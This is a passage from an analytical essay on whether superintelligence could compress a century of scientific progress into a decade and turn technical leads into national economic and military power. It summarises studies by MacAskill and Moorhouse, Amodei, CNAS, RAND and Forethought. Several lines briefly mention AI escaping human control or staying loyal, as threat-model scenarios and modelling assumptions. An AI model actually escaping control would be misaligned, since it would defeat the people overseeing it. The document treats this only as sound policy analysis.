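A is the level of technology, S is research effort and α is a constant. The allowance for duplicated work, λ, is set at 0.75, so a hundredfold increase in effort makes research only about 30 times faster. The rate at which ideas get harder to find, β, is set at 2.4. When effort grows by 4% a year, technology settles at a growth rate of 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4, or 1.25% a year. A century of progress means a hundred years of growth at that rate.

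For progress to be ten times as fast, research effort must first jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. It must then grow by 40% a year instead of 4%, because the easy ideas run out ten times as quickly. Ten years of 40% growth multiplies it by another 29. The total increase over the decade is about 620-fold, an average of slightly less than doubling every year.

Their cautious scenario easily exceeds this. It assumes that power shortages have stopped training runs from getting larger and that there is no intelligence explosion, but AI research effort still grows fivefold a year after parity. Over the decade, effort grows about ten million-fold, enough, under the equation, for more than 300 years of progress. In their aggressive scenario, effort keeps growing 25-fold a year and ends up about a hundred trillion times larger.

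The calculation so far treats research as pure thinking, but research also needs laboratories, equipment and people to run them. MacAskill and Moorhouse account for this by giving thinking 70% of the weight and physical inputs 30%. If physical inputs don't grow at all, the same steps give a requirement of about 7,400-fold. For their final estimate, they instead round the requirement for pure thinking to 1,000-fold and multiply it by ten to be safe, which gives 10,000-fold. One passage of the paper gives ten billion-fold as the cautious estimate of the increase, but the fivefold annual growth in the paper's own table gives ten million-fold, which is still 1,000 times the requirement.

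The conclusion depends more on the form of the equation than on these numbers. The formula sets the elasticity of substitution between thinking and physical work at 1, so enough thinking can always make up for a shortage of laboratories. At an elasticity of 0.5, with laboratories fixed, even unlimited thinking would raise effective research effort only 3.3-fold. At two thirds, the limit would be about 11-fold. Both are below the initial 21.5-fold jump, so a century of progress in a decade would also require many more laboratories.

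MacAskill and Moorhouse concede part of this in a footnote credited to Phil Trammell. It uses a simple model in which AI first does all the research tasks that can run in parallel, until progress has to wait for experiments that can only run one after another. In this model, ten million times more research effort raises technological growth to about 20% a year, while a tenfold acceleration requires 15%. The 20% figure doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find, and they accept that the case "no longer seems clear" once it does.

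They still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. They argue that progress is an average across fields, so advances in mathematics and computer science could make up for a standstill in medicine. This reply is weak for anyone who cares about particular technologies, because advances in mathematics would not replace a missing cancer drug. Their better argument is that scarce experiments would become much more productive. AI could put the equivalent of millions of years of human work into choosing the most useful experiments. It could also reanalyse old data and replace some tests with simulations. Companies would also have a strong incentive to build more laboratories and automate them.

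### What intelligence cannot remove

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He guesses they could achieve the next 50–100 years of progress in biology within 5–10 years.

He also lists factors that would limit the speedup. Experiments take time because researchers must wait for biological processes in cells and animals. Data may be missing. Particle physicists, for example, already have many theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than we can. Laws, human habits and the rules for clinical trials add delays. Physical laws limit the speed of signals and the density of chips.

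Amodei expects these limits to restrict progress most at first. He thinks AI would gradually find ways around most of them, though never around the laws of physics. AI might invent a test on cells that replaces a test on live animals, or help people build a bigger particle accelerator sooner.

He bases his tenfold figure on the view that more than half of all progress in biology comes from roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things. He thinks cleverer researchers would make these discoveries much sooner. His best example is the gene-editing technique CRISPR. Biologists had known about the bacterial immune system behind it since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that it could be used to edit genes in general. The example is persuasive, but he chose it with hindsight, and nobody knows how many other neglected findings looked just as promising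 and would have led nowhere.

Amodei doubts that biology could make 100 years of progress in one year, because too many experiments would have to succeed on the first try. His estimate resembles that of MacAskill and Moorhouse, but it is not independent support for theirs. He offers it as a guess, his company would profit from such an AI, and he applies it to biology, where MacAskill and Moorhouse expect less acceleration than in mathematics because experiments are slow.

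### One drug, from candidate to approval

A hypothetical drug to slow Alzheimer's disease shows where the limits apply. The stages in the table are the usual ones, but the times are invented.

| Stage | Years now | Years with AI | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing the molecule | 3 | 0.1 | Making samples to test |
| Tests on cells and animals | 1.5 | 1 | Harm that appears only after months of doses |
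| Phase 1, a few dozen people | 1 | 0.5 | Raising the dose step by step |
| Phase 2, a few hundred people | 2 | 1.5 | Waiting for signs of benefit |
| Phase 3, a thousand people or more | 3 | 2 | Waiting for untreated patients to decline |
| Regulator's review | 1 | 0.4 | Expert meetings and public notice |
| Total | 11.5 | 5.5 | |

Even if AI could design a drug almost instantly, and could find patients, plan the trials and analyse the results within hours, the drug would reach the market only about twice as fast. The trials would still have to wait for the disease to get worse, which would take as long as before.

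Making drugs more effective would save more time than speeding up paperwork. Amodei points out that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. The number of patients required falls with the square of the effect, so a drug with three times the effect needs a ninth as many. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks two would have been enough. He expects future drugs that work very well to take about a year from start to finish.

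Even a very effective drug needs a trial large and long enough to check its safety. A trial needs about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000. If a side effect takes five years to appear, finding it will take at least that long, unless AI learns to predict it from cells or simulations. COVID was also a favourable case for fast vaccine trials, because infection was so common that the vaccines' benefit showed up within months.

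AI could develop thousands of drugs at once, so medicine as a whole might advance much faster than the development of any single drug. But researchers also use the results of each round of trials to decide what to try next. A decade has room for fewer than two rounds with a 5.5-year cycle, compared with ten with Amodei's one-year cycle, and his forecast depends heavily on getting close to ten.

### Discoveries that AI has made so far

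OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, presents a proof that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. The problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), the proof concerns a fluid driven by a smooth outside force and covers two of the institute's four versions of the problem. OpenAI used up to 10,000 AI agents at once for about 88 hours, at a cost of millions of dollars.

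OpenAI also released the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every logical step. A month later, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code does not match the written paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code contains a different solution from the paper's, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs. The theorem is therefore probably true, but the software may not have checked the proof in the paper.

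It is also unclear how far the AI worked alone. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent nearly a year on closely related problems, partly with OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI began its attempt after hearing rumours of a breakthrough. It says that neither its staff nor its agents saw the pair's work before its public release, but it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's sessions with the tool helped improve its models.

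On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts in 372 groups of results. It had tried about 4,000 problems, using on average as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. That suggests a success rate of very roughly one in ten. Many of the proofs are available in Lean, but mathematicians still have to assess the results. OpenAI says a single agent produced nearly every paper from a single prompt. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, regards such claims as unverified until others can use the model and reproduce the results.

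Another OpenAI result concerns Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. On 10 November a committee of five outside physicists accepted a proof that the theory is mathematically sound. They had checked that the Lean code addresses the right problem, but they do not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI has not published. The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. The physicist Edward Witten believes that ten people like Balaban would have finished the work by the 1990s. This supports the idea that more research effort would speed up science, at least where somebody has already found a promising approach. For the harder half of the problem, Witten sees no such approach and thinks a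 solution is "pretty far off".

On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. The same day, he and Buckmaster published a proof that fluid motion can break down without any outside force. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that specialists had certified the Riemann proof. But Hindustan Times' later article, *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, found no report that anyone outside the two teams had confirmed that either proof's code states the real problem. Lean, the software used to check the proofs, cannot check this. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard was nonetheless 98 or 99% certain that the Riemann proof was right. The fluid proof relies on a numerical certificate that Alpöge and Buckmaster had not yet released.

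The best-known success outside mathematics is AlphaFold, an older Google DeepMind system whose creators won a Nobel Prize in Chemistry. It has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratory methods would have needed 80 years to produce what AlphaFold did in one year. But AlphaFold mainly gives a protein's final shape, while experiments also reveal other properties that matter for drugs. It is also a specialised tool, so its success is little evidence that a general AI could run a whole research project.

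### Why mathematics may be a poor guide

Most of Amodei's limits don't apply to mathematics. A proof needs no cell cultures, patients or permits, and software such as Lean can check it in hours (17 for OpenAI's fluid proof). An AI can therefore make thousands of wrong attempts and keep the one that passes. Medicine and materials science have nothing comparable to Lean. In drug development, each wrong attempt may take months of laboratory work, and a trial result is only a statistical estimate.

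The 2026 results fit MacAskill and Moorhouse's expectation that fields based on reasoning would speed up first, but they are weak evidence that laboratory work will speed up similarly. AlphaFold shows that AI can replace much of one slow kind of experiment, but a new drug still has to go through all the other stages of development.

Even a correct proof may be of limited use until people understand it. Alpöge admits he doesn't yet fully understand Claude's parts of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis (RH). Mathematicians had long assumed the hypothesis was true and mainly hoped that a proof would give them new ideas. The number theorist Frank Calegari, who defended the release, wrote that now "the work on RH can begin."

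### The Genesis Mission

The United States has built a research policy on a milder version of these expectations. The Department of Energy leads the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025. The mission connects supercomputers, laboratories and data so that AI can help design, run and analyse research. It aims to double the productivity of American research and development within a decade, according to *Genesis Mission highlights research advancements*. This goal, which would require growth of about 7% a year, is far more modest than the tenfold acceleration that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect.

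The United States spends about $1 trillion a year on research and development. By comparison, about 15 federal agencies have committed a little over $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, and companies have pledged $2.5 billion, including computing power and access to models. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that both chambers of Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. A Senate committee proposed at most about $468 million for Genesis work, and by late November Congress had not passed a final budget. The mission's director, Darío Gil, says a lack of money is holding it back. He has also denied reports that his office is diverting other research funds to it (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

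The mission's first year produced 297 projects, chosen from more than 5,000 proposals. Twelve of them share $159 million for a second phase, and some address the limits that Amodei describes. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* describes a plan in San Diego to expand a database of RNA structures fivefold, which would supply missing data. Commonwealth Fusion Systems will model its fusion device on a computer, and Fermilab hopes to cut the time for some chip design from months to minutes. It will take years to find out whether the projects meet these goals.

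In an early example, researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory used Google's AlphaEvolve to improve scientific software on the Frontier supercomputer. In MeriTalk's *Oak Ridge National Laboratory Explores How AI Can Accelerate Scientific Discovery*, the computer scientist Oscar Hernandez says work that could have taken months or even years took "something like days". Experts still have to test and review the code before anyone uses it. The time saving is one researcher's estimate for one kind of task, and software is much quicker to test than a reactor or a drug.

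### Dangerous technologies and slow institutions

Faster research would also produce dangerous technologies sooner, including engineered pathogens and other new weapons. Amodei's later essay on the risks of AI, *The Adolescence of Technology*, makes this connection, starting from the same level of AI that he expects to cure diseases. Some of the limits that slow down medicine would slow down weapons less. A vaccine maker has to prove that the vaccine is safe and wait for approval, while someone building a biological weapon in secret does not.

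MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the problem for governments by imagining the history of 1925–2025 compressed into ten years. In this scenario, the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the American deliberations, wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

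Institutions also follow schedules that AI cannot shorten by itself. A key US meeting on emergency approval of the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because regulators had to give at least 15 days' public notice. Such a rule is easy to change in principle, but the notice period exists so that outsiders can take part, and a government that dropped every such safeguard would have fewer chances to catch mistakes.

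AI could also strengthen defences. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend developing protective technologies early, such as ultraviolet lamps that disinfect indoor air and systems that detect new pathogens. Superintelligent advisers might also help officials understand new developments, though people would still have to read the advice, argue about it and agree.

Mathematicians have already had trouble keeping up with AI's results. After the first OpenAI proof, more than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed an open letter of protest, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. OpenAI then set up an independent advisory group. The group urged AI companies to publish their results promptly and disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind them, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries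 of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI followed some of this advice in October but withheld the prompts and the computing time for each problem. Mathematicians can safely spend years checking the 722 manuscripts, but health authorities could not take that long to check hundreds of new findings about pathogens.

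## From economic and technical leads to national power

Superintelligence could make every country richer but leave some less secure. A country's ability to coerce others or refuse their demands depends on how its resources compare with theirs, so both relative and absolute gains matter in security policy. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in 1979 that insecure states considering a deal ask who will gain more from it, even when both sides would gain.

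Suppose two rival countries each produce $10 trillion a year and spend 3% of it, or $300 billion, on their armed forces. For the next five years, one grows by 20% a year and the other by 3%. The slower-growing country now produces 16% more than before, but if both still spend 3% on their armed forces, the faster-growing country spends about $746 billion a year and the slower one about $348 billion. To match its rival's military spending, the slower country would have to spend 6.4% of its output.

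Faster growth abroad isn't always a threat. The Netherlands, for example, does not rearm when Germany's economy grows faster than its own. In a 1991 model, the political scientist Robert Powell showed that relative gains hinder cooperation when a state could gain from using force, and matter much less when war would do it more harm than good. How far a state can use wealth to coerce others therefore depends partly on weapons, above all nuclear ones.

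Over the long run, economic and technical leads have often mattered more than any particular weapon. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), gives the example of the marine chronometer. Its makers wanted to help merchant ships find their longitude, but it also let European navies reach countries that had been safe from them.

### Five mechanisms

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, has described how such a lead might work between the United States and China. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published in August, proposes five mechanisms through which AGI could change the balance of power:

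- Economic growth and productive capacity, which pay for everything else a state does.
- Influence over the global information environment. If most of the world got its news and advice from one country's AI, that country could shape what people believe.
- New military capabilities.
- Large-scale misalignment or loss of control, which could hurt the state that built the AI as well as its rivals.
- Downstream political effects. Mass unemployment, for example, could divide a country and leave it less able to act abroad.

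A state could also lose power through these mechanisms. For example, a country might build AGI first, grow quickly for three years, and then spend the next three dealing with unrest at home.

CNAS also argues that having AGI would not automatically make a state dominant. The state would have to apply it to specific valuable tasks, and the AGI would have to do them more cheaply than the alternatives. For example, an AGI that can run a port is of little use if it costs more than the port's staff. CNAS concludes that in some cases AGI might not lead to dominance at all.

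The argument is weaker for superintelligence, which could itself help convert a lead into national power, for instance by finding cheaper ways to run the AI. CNAS calls its analysis "informed speculation" and assumes that AGI exists or is imminent, so the report is more useful as a list of what to examine than as evidence about what would happen.

### What a delay is worth

A first-mover advantage is a lasting benefit that goes to whoever reaches a capability first. Its size depends heavily on how long the others take to follow. In the example above, the faster economy is about 2.1 times as large as the slower one after five years, because (1.20/1.03)^5 is about 2.1. But suppose the second country gets the same AI after a delay of d years and then also grows by 20% a year. The ratio stops rising at that point and stays at

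(1.20/1.03)^d

A four-month delay gives a lasting ratio of 1.05, a lead too small to change what either country can force on the other. A three-year delay gives a ratio of 1.58, which is a substantial lead, although states have lived beside rivals whose economic lead was much larger.

Aschenbrenner expects far more. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*, he says that within a decade at most the leaders' GDP would "trounce" that of the countries behind them. If two economies started equal in size and the leader grew by the 30% a year he considers possible while the other grew by 3%, the leader's would be about ten times larger after ten years. But this assumes that the other country doesn't copy the technology during that time.

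The result changes if growth itself accelerates. In this invented example, the follower repeats the leader's path exactly one year late.

| Year | Leader's growth | Follower's growth | Ratio at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 3% | 1.17 |
| 2 | 40% | 20% | 1.36 |
| 3 | 80% | 40% | 1.75 |
| 4 | 160% | 80% | 2.52 |

The delay is still one year, but it produces a larger gap as growth accelerates. The follower repeats the leader's growth from the year before, so those years cancel out and the ratio equals the leader's latest annual growth factor divided by 1.03. The ratio rises while the leader's growth accelerates and falls when it slows. If the leader's growth fell back to 20% in the fifth year while the follower grew by 160%, the ratio would return to 1.17. A short delay can therefore produce a large but temporary lead, and a leader that wanted to keep it would have to use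 it before it shrank.

### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

In the table both countries follow the same timetable. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers a more extreme case, in which a larger economy grows faster because it is larger. The essay, which describes itself as speculative, asks whether a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage through growth alone, without attacking anyone. It uses the equation

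Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is a country's initial output and k is a constant. An economy on this path grows at the rate kY, so its growth rate doubles when its output doubles.

If two isolated economies start with outputs of 1.2 and 1, and k is 0.05, they initially grow by 6% and 5% a year. Their outputs are 3 and 2 after ten years, 12 and 4 after fifteen, and 30 and 5 after sixteen. The larger economy's output is then six times the smaller's, up from 1.2 times at the start. Eight months later, the equation gives the larger economy infinite output.

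Large economies today do not reliably grow faster than small ones, partly because countries trade. When they trade freely, growth depends on the size of the whole trading bloc. If the United States stayed at about 25% of world output and tried to grow without trade, the countries producing the other 75% could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country would need more than half of world output for its size to give it a growth advantage over the rest of the world combined.

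Forethought thinks the leading AI country could plausibly reach that position. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and the essay estimates that a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70%. (The American share is 25%, so it can't rise eightfold, but if American output rose from one third of the rest of the world's to eight thirds, its share would be 73%.) However, Britain's rise took generations, and its rivals had no AI to help them imitate it.

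Even a country with more than half of world output could not easily stop trading. No country makes advanced chips alone, and to do so the United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about chipmaking machines. Forethought considers a sudden break in trade that cuts everyone's output to a third, and argues that the leading country might accept this, or decouple gradually, if its economy would soon double every year. A government that faced an election during the slump might not accept it.

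According to Forethought's essay, the most convincing objection is that other countries could copy the leader's technology. To prevent this, the leader's government would have to stop its own companies from selling AI services, robots and chips abroad, at a large cost to national income. The essay tentatively concludes that the United States or China probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to block copying, which both countries may be unwilling or unable to make. It suggests that a bloc of the United States and its allies, or a small group that had seized control of one government, would be more likely to try.

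A country might also make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the rest while it was ahead would keep its advantage after others had copied its technology. This step would require much more advanced technology than the rest of the argument, and the essay leaves open whether rivals would allow it.

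### When a head start compounds

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, models how a leader's advantage in AI can compound while a follower catches up by copying. The model tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, how widely they use AI, and their stock of hardware. A parameter, λ, sets how the quality gap changes on its own. At λ = −0.2, the gap shrinks by about 20% a year as the follower catches up. If λ is positive, the gap widens, as it would in an intelligence explosion.

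Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, giving the leader a head start of 3 to 24 months and drawing parameters at random from wide ranges. In about a fifth of the simulations, the two economies converged again. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within twenty years, which requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster. The share of simulations that reached this hundredfold gap rose from about 42% with a 3-month head start to about 60% with a 24-month one.

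These percentages are not forecasts, because more than 60% of the simulations contained an intelligence explosion by assumption. This followed from drawing λ evenly between −0.30 and 0.50. Comparing the simulations with and without an explosion is more informative. Roughly four in five of those with an explosion ended in a hundredfold gap, against about one in twenty of those without. Nearly all the hundredfold gaps without an explosion came from a loop in which the leader spent its higher income on more hardware, used its AI more widely, and improved the AI with what it learned.

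The follower's chances of stopping this also depend on λ. In one set of runs, the follower waits until the leader is five times as rich, then restricts the leader's access to chips and other supplies. Medium-strength restrictions prevent a hundredfold gap in about 68% of the cases without an explosion and only 6% of those with one. The follower would need some control over the leader's supplies, such as China's over gallium, a metal used in chips. Sytsma also assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly and never escapes control, and both assumptions make a lead look more valuable.

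### Fast followers

A fast follower is a state or company that matches a leader's capability after a short delay. Past measurements suggest that AI has had many fast followers, and that they have been months behind, not many years. Around the start of 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. In October 2025, it estimated an average lag of about three months for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Its estimate a year earlier was closer to a year. The lag depends on the benchmarks and the period, and none of these estimates covers the models of late 2026.

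*Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, published by the White House Council of Economic Advisers in January 2026, cites a Microsoft finding that only seven countries had a model among the world's top 200, and that the last of them, Israel, was just 11 months behind the United States.

Followers catch up partly because a leader's success shows them what works. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 in 2024, it published a graph showing that performance improved as the model used more computing power on each answer. Forethought thinks the announcement alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. The Chinese company DeepSeek soon built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques.

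Distillation is more direct. A developer sends a rival's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The leader can ban suspicious customers, but as long as it sells access, customers can collect the answers as training data. Theft would save even more time. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who stole the file could run the model without repeating the training.

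Spying helped the Soviet Union end the American nuclear monopoly, but it might work less well against an automated laboratory. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Forethought's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that once AI does the research, no human employees will know the secrets and no spies can join the team. The commenter also expects the leader's AI to be better at stopping hackers. Leaks would then be rarer, provided that the AI systems themselves are loyal, but a rival would still need to steal the file containing the model's weights only once.

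### Chips and the value of six months

A follower with stolen weights would still need chips to run the model. According to Segal, the United States had about 75% of the world's AI computing clusters in May 2025, weighted by performance, and China had 15%. These figures come from a dataset that covered only 10–20% of global capacity, as the Council of Economic Advisers notes, so the true ratio could be quite different from five to one.

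The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022, and tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. The controls exploit Chinese developers' dependence on American hardware, which they have used to train almost all of their models, but the controls did not stop them from training competitive models. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) reports that in September Washington was still deciding how, or whether, to limit China's access to the best chips.

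Nobody knows how much national power a country gains from a lead in chips. Pruet and colleagues ask whether a country with ten times its adversary's computing power would make scientific discoveries at a decisively faster pace, and leave the question open. To help answer it, they propose measuring how much AI output of a given quality a country can sustain and how long its government would need to redirect its chips in an emergency. A country whose chips belong to dozens of companies might sustain a lot of output but need a long time to redirect the chips.

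The best argument for a first-mover advantage is that a small lead in time could become a large lead in capability. Sytsma cites an estimate that software progress has recently had the same effect as doubling a developer's computing power every six months. On that trend, a follower six months behind has half the leader's effective computing power per chip. By the same estimate, automating AI research could shorten the doubling time to one or two months. A six-month lead would then give the leader 8 to 64 times the follower's effective computing power per chip, a larger advantage than the whole American lead in chips.

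The arithmetic in this argument is sound, but the leader benefits only if three conditions hold. Research must accelerate as much as the estimate suggests, and for long enough. The follower must fail to steal or reproduce the improved software. The 64-fold gain in efficiency must also produce something more valuable than a cheaper version of what the follower already has. Pruet and colleagues describe two extremes. If capability rises gradually with resources, a small lead stays small, but if it jumps at certain thresholds, the first country to cross one could gain a decisive advantage. They add that AI models have tended to improve at mathematics, coding and writing together, so the first country to cross one threshold may well be the first to cross many.

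### Invention and diffusion

Getting the best AI first may matter less than using it widely. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes this case in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that earlier power transitions depended mainly on diffusion, the slow spread of a general-purpose technology through the whole economy. A common alternative view is that a country rises by dominating new industries and collecting the profits before others can enter.

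Having many ordinary engineers mattered more than having the most brilliant scientists in two past contests for economic leadership. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemistry, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding attributes this largely to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through American industry, which had many mechanical engineers able to use them. In the 1980s, Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. Ding points to America's larger supply of computer engineers and wider use of computers across the economy to explain why it did not.

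The theory rests on a few historical cases, so it can't settle what will happen with AI, and the United States had other advantages, such as its size. But the theory fits what people who have to adopt AI say. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, told Pruet and colleagues that you can't eat a feast if your jaw is wired shut, meaning that an armed force gains nothing from AI it cannot absorb. Pat Fitch of Los Alamos National Laboratory worried most about a country quietly using AI to put fusion power on the grid or build a $500 electric car.

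The American and Chinese governments appear to disagree on this question. JPMorganChase describes the United States as betting that frontier capability will bring an unassailable advantage, and China as betting on adoption, scale and AI in physical machines. If Ding is right, China could trail in every ranking of models and still gain more power from AI, provided its firms used it better. Ding doubts that China is good at this, and has argued that it has a weaker record of spreading new technologies than of inventing them.

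Superintelligence could weaken Ding's argument because it might drive its own adoption. Factories needed decades to benefit from electricity because people had to learn about it and rebuild their plants around it. A superintelligence could write the software that connects it to a company's old systems, teach the staff and redesign the production line. AI would also supply large amounts of the engineering labor that is scarce in Ding's theory. Courts, regulators, unions and wary customers would still slow adoption, as would the need to build new machines.

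However, technology that spreads by itself can also spread abroad. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling their services abroad. Forethought gives the example of an American superintelligence that teaches German workers to build advanced robots with existing German machines. The robots would then be in Germany and could build the next generation there. If several American companies compete for the contract, the German firm may keep most of the profit. Easy diffusion would therefore favour the leading country only if it kept the best AI at home, but it would then give up much of the income that makes the lead valuable.

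### Companies that rival states

A company might be the first to hold superintelligence. According to Segal, US private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government spent about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025. Pruet and colleagues find it plausible that private spending on advanced AI now exceeds the military research budget of nearly every country.

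Money gives the laboratories some of the powers of a state. Segal warns that they could set technical standards before governments do, or cut a weak country off from computing power or models in a tax dispute. They also know more about their systems than any regulator does. Their interests can also differ from their governments' interests. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) predicts that commercial incentives will shape how AI spreads. A company that makes its money by selling access has a reason to oppose restrictions that would preserve a national lead.

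In one essay, Forethought considers whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, and would then have to acquire more physical capital than everyone else combined before a competitor caught up. The essay puts the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion. A company that started with $1 trillion of machines would have to double them every month for nine months to pass that figure. The author thought a doubling time of about a year was more likely just after AGI, though he later wrote that an intelligence explosion in software would make the faster pace more plausible. He still considers it unlikely that a company will outgrow the world.

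A government also has obvious ways to stop a company that is doubling its factories every month. It controls the land, the power supply and the police, and such rapid growth would be hard to overlook. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons, which began in late 2025, shows that each side depends on the other. Segal reports that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk while US forces were using its model Claude to support operations in Iran.

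### Allies and countries without frontier AI

America's allies depend on access to American models and chips, but some of them control parts of the supply chain that the United States can't quickly replace. Pax Silica, the US-led partnership on AI supply chains, includes Japan, which makes chipmaking equipment, and Qatar, which invests in data centres. The United States would also need its allies' output to form a trading bloc that accounts for more than half of the world economy.

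Those allies might hesitate to help. Forethought compares the situation to 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them trade only with one another and outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Similarly, an ally that helps exclude China might be excluded next. A shared ideology or binding promises could reassure it, but it would still give up a bargaining position that it could not easily recover.

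Middle powers such as India, South Korea and the members of the European Union hope to specialise in one part of the supply chain. Segal says they also hope that spreading AI through their economies will matter as much as inventing it. Ahmed and Chorev (2026), in *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, instead expect the gap between middle powers and great powers to grow. They also expect the great powers to struggle to turn AI into dominance, because these countries too depend on foreign resources and partners, and have trouble adopting AI at home.

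How many countries keep up will depend largely on how much computing power the technology requires. Pruet and colleagues suggest that if the important thresholds require far more than anyone has used so far, only the United States and perhaps China will reach them, and other countries could become militarily irrelevant unless they secure an international agreement. If the thresholds require little computing power, many countries could keep up, but small groups could also develop destabilising weapons.

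*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a 2025 RAND report by Pavel, Ke and colleagues, describes eight scenarios. geopolitic.ro (2025) reproduces RAND's summary of three of them. In "The New '90s", a few centralised projects develop AGI and the United States pulls ahead of everyone else. In "Cold War 2", decentralised development strengthens America's rivals, especially China. In "The Corked Bottle", a large AI malfunction leads the world to halt development. The scenarios have no probabilities attached, but the first two show how AGI could restore or end American primacy, depending on how many actors can build it.

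The poorest countries have the least influence over these developments. The Council of Economic Advisers asks whether AI will cause a second "Great Divergence", the period when industrialising countries became much richer than the rest of the world. It reports that low-income countries accounted for less than 1% of global use of generative AI in 2024, partly for lack of electricity, while middle-income countries accounted for half. Developing countries might use AI mainly through smartphones, skipping a stage as many did when they adopted mobile phones without building landline networks.

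The council writes for an administration that wants American dominance in AI. It mostly describes the present and leaves AGI out of its analysis, so its figures on investment and use show which countries start in a good position, but not whether superintelligence would widen the gap. That depends on whether poor countries could buy access to it and what they could offer in return once their labour had lost its value.

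## What military advantages superintelligence could bring

A bigger economy can pay for a stronger army, but that takes years. Superintelligence might also strengthen an army directly and much sooner. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls the boldest version of this idea the "dominance doctrine". Its supporters believe the first state to build superintelligence could neutralise its opponents' defences cheaply and at little risk. Supporters of the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over much human work without producing any weapon that lets one state prevail over all the others.

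Superintelligence could help an armed force conduct cyber operations, improve intelligence and command, field large numbers of autonomous weapons, and develop new weapons faster. These uses differ mainly in how much physical work they require before they affect an enemy. A cyber attack requires the least, and a drone army probably requires the most.

### RAND's five problems

Mitre (2025) presented *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* to a US Senate subcommittee, repeating the argument of a paper that he and his RAND colleague Joel Predd had published under the same title in February. He asked the senators what the government would do if a laboratory announced a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of people.

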